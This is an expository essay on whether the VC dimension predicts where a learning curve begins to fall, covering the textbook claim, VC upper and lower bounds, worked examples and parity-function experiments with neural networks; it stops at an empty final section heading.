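# Does the VC dimension tell you where a learning curve starts to fall?

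## The textbook claim and the terms it uses

A learning curve shows how well a machine-learning algorithm performs on new cases as the number of training examples grows. Practitioners use such curves to compare algorithms and to judge whether more data would be worth collecting. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. In work on neural networks, "learning curve" often means something different, a plot of error against the number of passes through a fixed data set.

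Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) write in their widely used textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*, that under certain conditions the error "must start decreasing once the training set size is larger than the VC-dimension". The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a number that measures how flexible a set of rules is. Mathematicians can work it out for many sets of rules before anyone collects data, so if the claim holds, a practitioner would know in advance how many examples to gather before expecting any improvement.

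### Error, expected error and the class of rules

In two-label classification, a fixed probability distribution generates examples, each consisting of an input and its label, such as an email and whether it is spam. A learner receives m independent examples, the training set, and returns a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. Choosing labels by tossing a fair coin gives an error of 1/2 whatever the distribution, so 1/2 is the chance level.

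The error depends on which m examples the learner gets. Averaging over all training sets of size m gives the expected error, and the learning curve is the expected error as a function of m, for one learner and one distribution. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, distinguish this expected curve from an individual learning curve, which uses a single training set at each size. An unlucky training set can make an individual curve rise, but it can't explain a rise in the expected curve.

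The learner chooses its rule from a hypothesis class, a set of rules fixed in advance. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a learner that picks whichever rule in the class makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Often many rules tie, and an ERM may pick any of them, so a class usually has many ERMs.

A problem is realizable if some rule in the class makes no errors. If none does, the error of the best rule in the class is the approximation error. The rest of the learner's error is the estimation error, and it is the only part that more data can reduce.

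Threshold rules on the number line are a small example of all this. Each rule has a cut-off a, and gives label 1 to numbers below a and label 0 to the others. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true cut-off is 1/2, so the problem is realizable. One ERM puts its cut-off just above the largest example with label 1, or at 0 if it has none. Its error is the distance from that cut-off to 1/2. This distance is greater than t only if none of the m examples lands in the interval of length t just below 1/2, which has probability (1 − t)^m. Integrating over t from 0 to 1/2 gives an expected error of (1 − (1/2)^(m+1)) / (m + 1). The resulting learning curve is 0.5 with no examples, 0.375 with one, 0.292 with two and 0.091 with ten. For the same class and distribution, a different ERM, which puts its cut-off in the middle of the range that fits the examples, has an expected error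 of 0.125 after one example, a third of the first ERM's.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of k points if its rules can produce all 2^k possible labellings of them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest such set, d is infinite.

For thresholds, d is 1. Any single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the cut-off lies. No threshold gives label 0 to the smaller of two points and label 1 to the larger, so the class shatters no pair.

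Another example is the class of axis-aligned rectangles in the plane. Each rule labels points + inside some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides and − outside it. The class shatters four points placed at the north, east, south and west of a compass, because for any subset of them some rectangle contains exactly that subset. It can't shatter any set of five points. A leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point make up at most four of the five, and any rectangle that contains them also contains the rest. So no rule can label them + and a remaining point −, and d is 4.

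In both examples d equals the number of adjustable quantities, one cut-off or four sides. For linear classifiers, which split a space of N dimensions with a flat boundary, d is N + 1. But d can differ from the number of adjustable quantities. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class of sine-wave rules with one adjustable frequency and infinite VC dimension.

The best intuitive reason to expect something to happen to the learning curve at d is that the class cannot produce every labelling of more than d points. Suppose the class shatters a set of points and the learner has seen the labels of half of them. Every labelling of the other half is still possible, so the examples carry no information about it. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put it, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." The maximum number of labellings the class can produce on m points is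 2^m up to m = d. Past that point, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it can grow only polynomially. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a sharp change.

The change is sharp in the long run but hardly visible at d, so it gives little reason to expect a learning curve to turn there. With d = 4, a class can produce all 16 labellings of some set of four points. By the lemma, it can produce at most 31 of the 32 labellings of five points, 386 of the 1,024 labellings of ten, and 6,196 of the roughly one million labellings of twenty.

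### The passage in Section 11.3

The sentence about the VC dimension comes from a discussion of what to do when a learned rule performs badly on test data. One can get more examples, enlarge or shrink the hypothesis class, or change how the inputs are represented, and the right choice depends on whether the problem is approximation error or estimation error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use two scenarios to show that low training error isn't enough to tell which it is. In both, an ERM learner uses a class of VC dimension d and makes no mistakes on its training set. In the first, the training set has fewer than d examples and the approximation error is high. In the second, the training set has more than 2d examples and the approximation error is zero.

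The textbook proposes using a learning curve to tell these situations apart. The curve shows the error on the training examples and on a separate validation set after training on the first 10% of the data, then the first 20%, and so on. According to the textbook, if there are fewer than d examples, the validation error should be about 1/2 for every prefix, because the learner has not really learned anything. If the approximation error is zero and the data are plentiful, the validation error should start out constant and then fall. The "must" applies to this second case.

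A two-panel illustration accompanies the text, with training error and validation error plotted against m in each panel. According to the caption, the left panel shows the case where the number of examples is always smaller than d, and the right panel shows the case where the approximation error is zero and the number of examples is larger than d. The caption has d where the text has 2d, and its description of the left panel omits the high approximation error.

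Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David then advise on whether to collect more data. If the validation error has begun to fall, they recommend more data if one can afford it, with a smaller class as another reasonable option. If the validation error stays around 1/2, there is no evidence that the class contains a good rule, and more data may not help at all. More data could still be informative, since at some point either the validation error will start to fall or the training error will start to rise. But they suggest trying a smaller class first if examples are expensive. A reader who trusts the passage will therefore treat a curve that is still flat well past d as a sign that the class is wrong, and may stop collecting data.

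### Three claims in one

The passage combines three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Below d the curve is flat, near 1/2.
2. The decline starts at d.
3. Once under way, the decline continues.

The claim about where the decline starts could also be read more weakly, as saying that the curve has begun to fall by the time m passes d, and perhaps earlier. An early decline would then be consistent with the "must", though it would still contradict the flat stretch. The wording gives the least support to the claim that the decline continues. A curve that "must start decreasing" could later rise, and a few lines further on Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write only that the validation error "tends to decrease" with more data and that, for finite d, it converges to the approximation error, which it could do even if it sometimes rose along the way.

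The conditions in the text are that the learner is an ERM, that the approximation error is zero, and that there are more than d examples (or more than 2d). The text leaves out three other things that matter.

Where a learning curve starts to fall depends partly on the distribution. Suppose a class has d = 1,000 and the distribution always produces the same input. In a realizable problem, every ERM then has zero error after one example. This case is trivial, but it shows that d alone cannot determine where the decline starts. The theorems that involve d are worst-case statements covering all distributions at once. Bousquet, Moran, Shafer, Tolstikhin and others point out in a 2023 paper that the classic lower bounds trace only the upper envelope of the learning curves for individual distributions, and that each of those curves may fall much faster than the envelope.

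The starting error also depends on the choice of ERM. Suppose that the class shatters 1,000 points, the distribution is uniform over them, and 900 of them are labelled +. An ERM that assigns + to every unseen point has an error of at most 0.1 from the start, while one that assigns − to those points starts at 0.9, even though both fit every training set perfectly. The starting error is 1/2 if the learner tosses a coin for each unseen point, or if one averages over all possible labellings of the 1,000 points, but neither is part of the definition of an ERM.

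Finally, the passage does not specify whether the curve is an average. Training on prefixes of one data set produces an individual curve, and no theorem can guarantee that it falls, because the next few examples may be misleading. "Must" makes sense only for the expected error. Viering and Loog describe a hold-out set and k-fold cross validation as the popular ways to estimate this error. As a good alternative, they recommend drawing random training sets of each size, testing each resulting rule on the remaining examples, and averaging the results.

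### Does every small sample allow a perfect fit?

Just before the two scenarios, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider a class of VC dimension d and a distribution for which the approximation error is 1/4. They state that every ERM will have zero training error as long as the training set has fewer than d examples. If this were true in general, training error would be uninformative on training sets that small, and a learner using any class could fit anything and would therefore learn nothing.

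It is not true in general. Three points in a horizontal row, labelled +, −, +, are a counterexample. Any rectangle that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so the best rectangle misclassifies one of the three, even though three is less than the VC dimension of rectangles, which is four. The example also fits the book's numbers if the distribution produces the left and right points with probability 3/8 each and the middle one with probability 1/4. The best rectangle then covers all three points and errs only on the middle one, so the approximation error is exactly 1/4. About 21% of training sets of size three contain all three points, and on those every ERM has a training error of 1/3.

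The mistake is to read "at least one set" as "every set". *Multivariate Analysis from a Statistical Point of View* cautions that a VC dimension of d means the class shatters at least one set of d points, not necessarily all of them. Shattering fails whenever one of three points lies inside the box that the other two span, even if the points are not in an exact row. If the horizontal and vertical positions are independent and continuous, this happens to a random triple with probability 1/3.

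The remark does hold for some classes. Linear classifiers in N dimensions shatter any N + 1 points in general position, meaning points without special alignments such as three on one line. Random points from a continuous distribution are almost surely in general position. The remark also holds if all the inputs come from one shattered set and each input has a fixed label. If the labels are noisy, it can fail even then, because the same input may appear twice with different labels, and no rule fits both.

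The rectangle example also weakens the claim that the curve is flat below d, which is 4 here. If some rectangle labels every point correctly, two positive examples determine the label of every point in the box between them, so the learner already has information about inputs it has never seen.

### Who repeats the claim and who disputes it

Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, restate the sentence in their introduction as a finding that performance begins to improve once the training set exceeds the VC dimension. They then argue that ERMs over classes of finite VC dimension are monotone, meaning that their expected error never rises as examples accumulate. But they prove monotonicity only for a distribution that they build from the standard upper bound on the error, and an upper bound can fall steadily while the error itself goes up and down. Loog and Viering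 cite the sentence as evidence that most AI researchers expect more data to help.

Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) make the best-known objection in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*. They quote the sentence and then construct problems on which standard ERMs get worse on average with one more example, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. They measure performance by the loss that each learner minimises, such as squared error, and not by the share of wrong labels. They dispute that the curve keeps falling, but they do not examine where it starts to fall or whether it is flat before that.

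## What VC theory guarantees about expected error

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do not prove that the error must start decreasing past the VC dimension d. The nearest proven results are bounds on the expected error that depend only on d and on m, the number of training examples. An upper bound shows that some learner has an expected error of at most a certain level on every realizable problem. A lower bound shows that, for every learner, there is a realizable problem on which its expected error is at least a certain level.

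### Leaving one example out

Axis-aligned rectangles, with d = 4, give a simple example of a good upper bound. Suppose the learner returns the smallest rectangle around its positive examples. If we draw m + 1 examples independently from the same distribution and train on all but one, the held-out example is equally likely to be any of them. The expected error is therefore the expected fraction of the m + 1 examples that the learner would get wrong after training on the other m. It gets an example wrong only if that example is positive and lies outside the smallest rectangle around the other positives. Such a point lies further left, right, up or down than every other positive point, and at most four points can do that. So the expected error is at most 4/(m + 1), whatever the distribution.

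*Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1988) gives a predictor whose expected error is at most d/(m + 1) for every class, where d is the class's VC dimension and m is the number of training examples.

The predictor uses the one-inclusion graph. For m + 1 fixed inputs, the graph's points are the labellings that the class can produce, and a line joins any two that differ on exactly one input. A learner that knows every label but one has either one possible labelling left, and can't go wrong, or two, which are joined by a line. An arrow on each line points to the labelling that the learner would choose. If v is the true labelling and each label is hidden in turn, the learner errs once for each arrow that leads away from v. The aim is to direct the arrows so that at most d lead away from any labelling.

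This is possible if the graph, and every part of it, has at most d times as many lines as labellings. *Shifting, One-Inclusion Mistake Bounds and Tight Multiclass Expected Risk Bounds* presents a proof of this by Haussler. He writes each labelling as a string of 0s and 1s, then goes through the inputs one by one, changing a 1 to a 0 wherever the resulting string is not already on the list. Each pass leaves the number of strings unchanged and never reduces the number of lines or raises the VC dimension. Repeating this until nothing changes gives a list in which changing any 1 to a 0 produces another listed string. If a string has k ones, the list therefore contains all 2^k labellings of those k inputs, so k is at most d. Each line joins two strings that differ in a single 1, so counting each line at the string with the extra 1 gives at most d lines per string.

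For thresholds the graph is a chain. With the inputs in increasing order, each labelling is a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, and its neighbours have one more 1 or one fewer. Pointing every arrow towards the labelling with fewer 1s gives the first threshold learner from the previous section, which put its cut-off just above the largest example with label 1. Its exact error there stays below the bound of 1/(m + 1) and is almost equal to it by ten examples.

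The bound d/(m + 1) first falls below 1/2, the error rate of random guessing, at m = 2d. Rubinstein and colleagues tightened it for small samples by letting the predictor choose between the two ends of a line at random, with suitable probabilities. Their bound is 1/2 for m below d and (2^d − 1)/(2^(d+1) − 1), slightly less than 1/2, at m = d.

This is the theory's best support for the textbook's sentence, since the bound first drops below the chance level of 1/2 exactly when m reaches d. But the improvement is tiny at first. For d = 10 the bound is 0.4998 at ten examples, 0.474 at fifteen and 0.412 at twenty. For d = 100 it is below 1/2 by only about 2 × 10⁻³¹ at a hundred examples. The bound is also for a special learner, the one-inclusion predictor, which decides each test input separately. The resulting rule need not belong to the class, so the predictor is not in general an ERM.

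### Any learner that fits its training set

In a realizable problem, every ERM is consistent, meaning it returns a rule from the class that makes no mistakes on the training set. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proves a bound that covers all consistent learners.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of m examples. Suppose some rule in the class fits the first sample perfectly but has error greater than ε. If m is at least 2/ε, the rule makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample with probability above 1/2. If the 2m examples are then pooled and shuffled, the probability that all of those mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2), since each further mistake has at most an even chance of landing there. The class can label the 2m inputs in at most Π(2m) ways. Summing over these labellings shows that the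 probability that any rule in the class fits the training set and still has error above ε is at most 2Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2). By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2m) grows only polynomially once 2m is greater than d, so this bound approaches zero as m grows.

It can take many examples for this guarantee to become useful. Integrating this probability over ε, capped at 1, bounds the expected error by about (2/m)(log₂ Π(2m) + 2.44). For d = 10, using the Sauer–Shelah count for Π, the probability formula does not rule out even an error of 1 until there are 115 examples. The bound on expected error first drops below 1/2 at m = 290, or 29d. At m = 1,000 it is 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the one-inclusion predictor. More careful versions of the shuffling argument, with a second sample larger than the first, lower the 290 to about 110, which is still 11d.

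Slack in the proof explains only part of this gap. Hanneke and Wang (2026) note in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* that ERMs can be suboptimal, and a small example shows how. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, all equally likely, and the class contains every rule that gives + to at most ten of them. Its VC dimension is 10. Let the true label be − everywhere. An ERM can then give + to any ten inputs it has not seen. Suppose it always does so. Its error is 0.01 as long as at least ten inputs remain unseen, which is certain up to m = 990 and almost certain up to about 3,500. At 3,500 examples the one-inclusion bound is 0.003, less than a third of this ERM's error.

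The example meets every condition in the textbook passage, yet the curve stays exactly flat until 99d. It is flat at 0.01 rather than at the textbook's 1/2. With 20 inputs instead of 1,000, the curve does match the textbook's picture. The same learner's error is exactly 1/2 up to ten examples, starts to fall with the eleventh, just past d, and reaches about 0.36 at twenty. The learner's tie-breaking is perverse, though. An ERM that predicts + only for inputs it has seen labeled + makes no errors on either problem, even with no examples.

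### High probability, and learners with the best possible rate

Much of VC theory bounds the probability of a large error instead of the expected error. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the goal is a sample size at which the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner can achieve this for every ε and δ exactly when its expected error tends to zero, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set as an exercise.

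At a given sample size, a learner's expected error and the error it achieves with high probability can differ greatly. An expected error of 0.01 is compatible with a learner that gets everything wrong after one training set in a hundred and everything right after the others. Without further information, one can conclude with 99% confidence only that the error is at most a hundred times its expected value. Warmuth had conjectured that the one-inclusion predictor is always optimal in the high-probability sense as well as in expectation. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted the conjecture.

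The best possible high-probability bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. Hanneke found the first learner to achieve it in 2016, building on work by Simon, and several simpler ones have followed. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) points out that three of these learners train an ERM on each of several parts of the data and take a majority vote. Hanneke's uses m^0.79 voters, or 243 for 1,024 examples, each trained on at least half the data. Bagging trains each voter on a random resample, and the number of voters it needs grows only with log(m/δ). *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that three voters are enough, each trained on its own third of the data.

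Voting helps because the majority errs on an input only if at least two of the three voters do. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose each voter picks its ten unseen inputs at random. Each voter then has an error of 0.01, but the probability that two particular voters both wrongly label a given input + is 0.0001, so the vote has an expected error of about 0.0003.

These results settle how the guaranteed error shrinks for large m, but they are little help in finding where a learning curve begins to fall. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound has a constant of 10⁷, so with d = 10 and δ = 0.01 it drops below 1/2 only after about 290 million examples. Hanneke and Wang instead use information theory to recover the order d/m for expected error. They pool 2m examples, train a majority of five on a random half, and show that its pattern of mistakes on the pool carries only on the order of d units of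 information about which half was used. The resulting bound on the error is d/m times a constant in the tens of thousands. Nobody would expect the real learners to be that bad. The aim was to find the right dependence on d and m, not to describe small samples.

### How badly every learner can do

The classic lower bound is the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose that m is at most d/2, and choose 2m points that the class shatters. Make them equally likely, and toss a fair coin for the true label of each. After m examples the learner has seen at most half of the points. The labels of the others are independent of the training set, so any prediction on those points is wrong with probability 1/2. The expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/4. Some labelling must then have an expected error of at least 1/4, and because the class shatters the points, some rule in the class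 produces that labelling without error.

With fewer examples, the lower bound gets closer to chance. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book replaces 2m points with km, which raises the bound to 1/2 − 1/(2k). Blumer and colleagues use all d points and get (d − m)/(2d). Both formulas give 0.45 for m = d/10. The second falls linearly from 1/2 at m = 0 to zero at m = d, so the no-free-lunch argument doesn't establish a flat stretch up to d and allows the error to fall from the first example.

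Past d the uniform distribution is no longer hard enough, because the learner soon sees most of the points. The remedy is to make most of the points rare. Choose d shattered points, and give d − 1 of them a probability of 1/(m + 1) each. One heavy point gets the rest. The test example is a light point that the learner has not seen with probability

((d − 1)/(m + 1)) · (1 − 1/(m + 1))^m,

which is at least (d − 1)/(e(m + 1)). Random labels make every learner wrong on half of these cases, so the expected error for the worst labelling is at least (d − 1)/(2e(m + 1)). This is the short proof that Rubinstein and colleagues give for d of at least 2 and m of at least d, and it shows that no learner can guarantee an expected error of smaller order than d/m. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture notes, uses a similar distribution to show that the error is greater than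 (d − 1)/(32m) with a probability of more than 1%.

The upper and lower bounds on expected error differ by a factor of about 2e, or 5.4. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the upper bound, due to Haussler and colleagues, is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1. So d and m alone almost completely determine the smallest expected error that a learner can guarantee on every realizable problem.

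### Random labels on a shattered set

The uniform distribution on d shattered points with random labels also has a learning curve that one can write down exactly. A test example is new to the learner if none of the m training examples hit the same point, which has probability (1 − 1/d)^m. On a new point every learner errs half the time. On a point that it has seen, a learner that fits its training set makes no mistake. The expected error is therefore

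(1/2)(1 − 1/d)^m.

For d = 100, the table compares this curve with the tightened one-inclusion bound, which holds for all distributions.

| Examples (m) | m/d | Expected error, uniform distribution and random labels | Tightened one-inclusion bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Each example multiplies the error by 0.99, so the first example reduces it most and nothing special happens at m = 100. The error halves every 69 examples. The VC dimension sets only the time scale, so with d = 1,000 the curve would be stretched by a factor of about ten.

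This curve averages over labellings as well as training sets, so it is what Viering and Loog call a problem-average learning curve. An ordinary learning curve is for one fixed distribution. But an ERM that chooses at random among all the labellings that fit its examples has exactly this curve for every fixed labelling, because it errs on each unseen point with probability 1/2 whatever the true label is.

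Training on examples from a shattered set doesn't help a learner predict the labels of unseen points, where its error stays at 1/2. Sutherland calls this the "off-sample" error and notes that, if one assumes nothing about the world, it is the same on average for all learners. But the ordinary expected error also counts test examples that repeat a training input. With only d possible inputs, repeats are common long before m reaches d, so memorising the training labels is enough to bring the curve down.

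### One bound, many curves

The lower bound of order d/m uses a different distribution for each m, so it doesn't imply that any single problem has a learning curve that falls like d/m. In the construction with one heavy point, each light point has probability 1/(m + 1). A light point of probability p adds p(1 − p)^m/2 to the expected error, and this is largest at p = 1/(m + 1). More common points are usually in the training set already, and rarer ones add little to the error. Keeping the expected error as large as possible therefore requires rarer light points as m grows.

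A learning curve describes a single distribution, which stays the same as m grows. For d = 100, giving each light point a probability of 0.001 is almost exactly the hardest choice for m = 1,000. If we keep that distribution for every m, the learner's expected error is 0.0495 × 0.999^m once it has seen the heavy point, which takes only a few examples. The next table compares this curve with the one for the uniform distribution and the two bounds.

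| Examples (m) | Uniform over 100 points | 99 light points of probability 0.001 | Lower bound for the worst distribution | Upper bound d/(m + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.100 |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0036 | 0.020 |

Under the uniform distribution, the expected error is slightly above the general lower bound at 100 examples and almost zero by 1,000. Under the distribution with rare points, the error matches the lower bound at 1,000 examples and is less than a tenth of it by 5,000. Both errors fall exponentially, but the bound falls only like 1/m because it depends on the worst distribution at each sample size, and that distribution changes as m grows.

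Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, state that the bad distributions in their bounds vary with the sample size, whereas an older result of Devroye's uses the same distribution for all sample sizes. Sutherland makes the same point about the no-free-lunch theorem. Its hard distribution depends on both the sample size m and the learner, so there need not be any single distribution on which a learner fails at every sample size. A separate theory covers how fast the error must fall for one fixed distribution.

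The upper bounds likewise allow the learning curve of a single distribution to fall, stay flat or rise beneath them. With d = 100, the guarantee d/(m + 1) falls from 0.20 at 500 examples to 0.10 at 1,000, but an error that rises from 0.02 to 0.05 over that range still satisfies it.

An upper bound limits how late a learning curve can start to fall. The one-inclusion predictor's expected error is at most 0.1 by m = 10d − 1, so if it was 1/2 at some smaller m, it has fallen in between. For ERMs in general, the corresponding sample sizes are larger by a logarithmic factor. The textbook's "must" is defensible to the extent that, in a realizable problem with finite d, a curve can't stay at 1/2 indefinitely and must leave that level by a moderate multiple of d. The theorems don't limit how early the decline can start. They also allow a curve to stay at chance until almost exactly d, and the class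 of parity functions has such a curve.

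## Parity functions: chance level until the VC dimension

A parity function labels a string of bits 1 if a particular subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the subset consists of the first and third bits, the string 1001 gets label 1 and the string 1011 gets label 0. For strings of n bits, we can write the subset as a string z with a 1 in each chosen position and 0s elsewhere, so the label of an input x is z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ modulo 2. The learner knows that some subset determines the labels, but not which one.

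There are 2^n parity functions, one for each subset. The class shatters the n strings that contain a single 1, because a parity function labels such a string 1 exactly when its subset includes the position of that 1. It can't shatter n + 1 strings, which would take 2^(n+1) different functions, so d = n.

### The exact curve

Suppose every string of n bits is equally likely. Each labelled example is a linear equation in the n unknown bits of z, and a learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination modulo 2. If r of the m examples are independent, meaning none of the r is a sum of others, exactly 2^(n−r) parity functions fit the data.

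Let the learner choose one of these at random. It picks the right one with probability 2^(r−n). If it picks a wrong one, its error is exactly 1/2. To see why, take a bit that belongs to one of the two subsets and not to the other. Flipping that bit changes one label and leaves the other alone, so the inputs fall into pairs, with one agreement and one disagreement in each. The expected error is therefore

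(1/2)(1 − 2^(r−n)).

*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* explains that if an input is a sum of examples already seen, its label must be the sum of their labels. This determines the labels of a fraction 2^(r−n) of all inputs. For any other input, half of the hidden subsets consistent with the examples give label 1 and half give label 0. No learner can therefore do better than the formula on average over all possible hidden subsets.

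Averaging the error over r gives the learning curve. When r examples are linearly independent, the next one is linearly independent of them with probability 1 − 2^(r−n). This probability is close to 1 until r is near n, so redundant examples rarely appear before then and r stays close to m. For n = 100 the expected error is as follows.

| Examples (m) | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.4995 |
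| 95 | 0.485 |
| 98 | 0.390 |
| 99 | 0.305 |
| 100 | 0.195 |
| 101 | 0.110 |
| 102 | 0.059 |
| 105 | 0.008 |
| 110 | 0.0002 |

The hundredth example reduces the error more than any other, by 0.110. After that, each example roughly halves the remaining error. All three of the textbook's claims hold here: the curve is flat near 1/2 below d, it falls at d, and it never rises again.

The average error changes smoothly near d, but each rule the learner returns has an error of either 0 or 1/2. At 100 examples, the learner returns the right subset for 61% of training sets and a rule no better than chance for the other 39%. It takes 101.6 examples on average to determine the subset with certainty.

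Even for parity functions, whether the learning curve stays at chance level until the VC dimension depends on the input distribution and the learner. If the inputs were only the 100 strings with a single 1, the curve would be the same as for the shattered set in the previous section, where the error has already fallen to 0.30 at 50 examples. If the inputs are uniform but the learner always picks the smallest subset that fits the examples, it will usually find a hidden subset of three bits after about twenty examples.

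### Sparse parities, where d is small

Parities on exactly k of the n bits make up a much smaller class. For k = 3 and n = 50 there are 19,600 such parities. Shattering 15 points takes 32,768 functions, so d is at most 14. It is at least 12, because we can divide 48 of the bits into three blocks of 16 and assign four points to each block, so that each of the 16 bits in a block gives a different one of the 16 possible labellings of its four points.

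A learner with enough time can try all 19,600 subsets and keep those that fit the examples. Each wrong subset fits m random examples with probability 2^(−m). If the learner picks at random from the subsets it kept, its expected error is about 0.47 at 10 examples, 0.21 at 14 and 0.005 at 20. The error again falls when the number of examples is close to d.

Trying every subset soon becomes impractical. With k = 10 and n = 300, d is at most 60, but there are about 1.4 × 10^18 subsets. Gaussian elimination is fast but needs a little over 300 examples, because it does not use the fact that the subset is small. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes a compromise for small k. The learner picks n^(1−1/k) of the bits at random, assumes that the hidden subset lies among them and solves the smaller system. This assumption is right about once in n attempts, so the learner needs about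 n repetitions. It uses on the order of n^(1−1/k) log n examples, which is fewer than n for large n but still far more than the roughly k log n that exhaustive search needs.

### Why gradient descent needs many more examples

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. Each step uses a batch of examples to estimate how the loss would change with each weight, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient descent therefore uses averages over examples, while Gaussian elimination uses the individual equations.

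Averages over examples reveal very little about a parity function. Two different parity functions agree on half of the inputs, so a wrong guess has 50% accuracy even if it differs from the hidden subset by only one bit. In the statistical query model, a learner can ask for the average of any bounded function of an example, but the answer is accurate only to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a bounded function can have a noticeable correlation with at most about 1/τ² parity functions, so each question tests only that many candidates.

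Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) turn this into a lower bound for networks in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*. For a network to succeed with probability δ on every k-bit parity, the product of its number of weights, its number of training steps and 1/τ² must exceed δ/2 times the number of k-bit subsets. Averaging m examples gives a tolerance τ of about 1/√m, so 1/τ² is roughly the number of examples. More data, a larger network, longer training or more attempts can each make up for a shortage of the others.

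For 3 bits out of 50, the bound puts practically no constraint on training, because a network with 5,000 weights meets it within a couple of steps. For 10 bits out of 300, a network with 3 million weights that trains for 100,000 steps would need more than a million examples to succeed half the time, although d is at most 60. But the theorem lets an adversary choose the error in each gradient, within the tolerance, and real sampling errors are not adversarial, so the bound is better read as a strong indication than as a limit on every real training run.

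Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, show how gradient descent eventually finds the hidden subset. Suppose a single neuron starts with all its weights at 1, and each input bit is coded as +1 or −1. The gradient for a bit in the subset equals, up to sign, the correlation between the majority function and a parity of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, it is the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is smaller. These differ by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging m examples leaves a random error of about 1/√m, so the difference becomes detectable once m is around n^(k−1). For 3 bits out of 50, this is 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

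For k = 3 and n = 50, the sample sizes at which different learners leave chance are then very different.

| Learner | Order of the sample size | For k = 3, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | k log n | about 14 |
| Gaussian elimination | n | about 50 |
| Gradient descent, narrow network | n^(k−1) | about 2,500, before constants |

The value of d is the same in every row. Here d is the VC dimension of the 3-bit parities, the smallest natural class that contains the target. The network chooses from a far larger class, and a network with thousands of weights can typically fit thousands of arbitrary labels. So its learning curve may not fall late relative to the network's own VC dimension.

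### What the experiments found

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Each kind, at some learning rate, reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. Every step used new examples, so plotting error against steps also shows how error changes with the number of examples. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell sharply. Barak and colleagues also prove that an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions together has an error of at least 49% for almost all of training.

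The networks were making progress during the flat stretch, since the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily while the error barely changed. The plateau also depends on the network's design. Wide networks whose neurons compute a k-th power, instead of the usual threshold-like function, improved gradually from the beginning.

Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on fixed training sets of different sizes. With many examples, the training error and the test error fell together. With very few, the network never learned the rule. With an intermediate number, it first memorised the training set while its test error stayed at chance, and learned the rule much later, a pattern called grokking. So at these intermediate sizes, the height of the learning curve depends on when training stops.

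Edelman and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, with about 200,000 training runs. They varied the training set size from 100 to a million, the network width from 10 to 100,000 neurons, and n from 50 to 300, with k equal to 3 or 4. A run succeeded if the test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. At some sample sizes, widening the network raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. With k = 4, n = 100 and 2,000 examples, some networks succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs. The VC dimension of the parity class is at most 21 in this case, so 2,000 examples is about 95 times that upper bound, but only 1/500 of n^(k−1), which is a million.

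They explain the benefit of width as a lottery. Suppose each neuron starts out connected to s randomly chosen bits. The chance that these include the whole hidden subset is only about (s/n)^k, but a neuron whose bits do include it needs only about s^(k−1) examples to pick out the right ones. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to contain such a neuron. This is a problem for predicting the decline from the network's VC dimension, because widening the network raises its VC dimension and makes the decline come earlier.

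As the training set grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed again, then succeeded once more at much larger sizes. Edelman and colleagues don't explain why, but they found that the sizes at which these changes happen depend on the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

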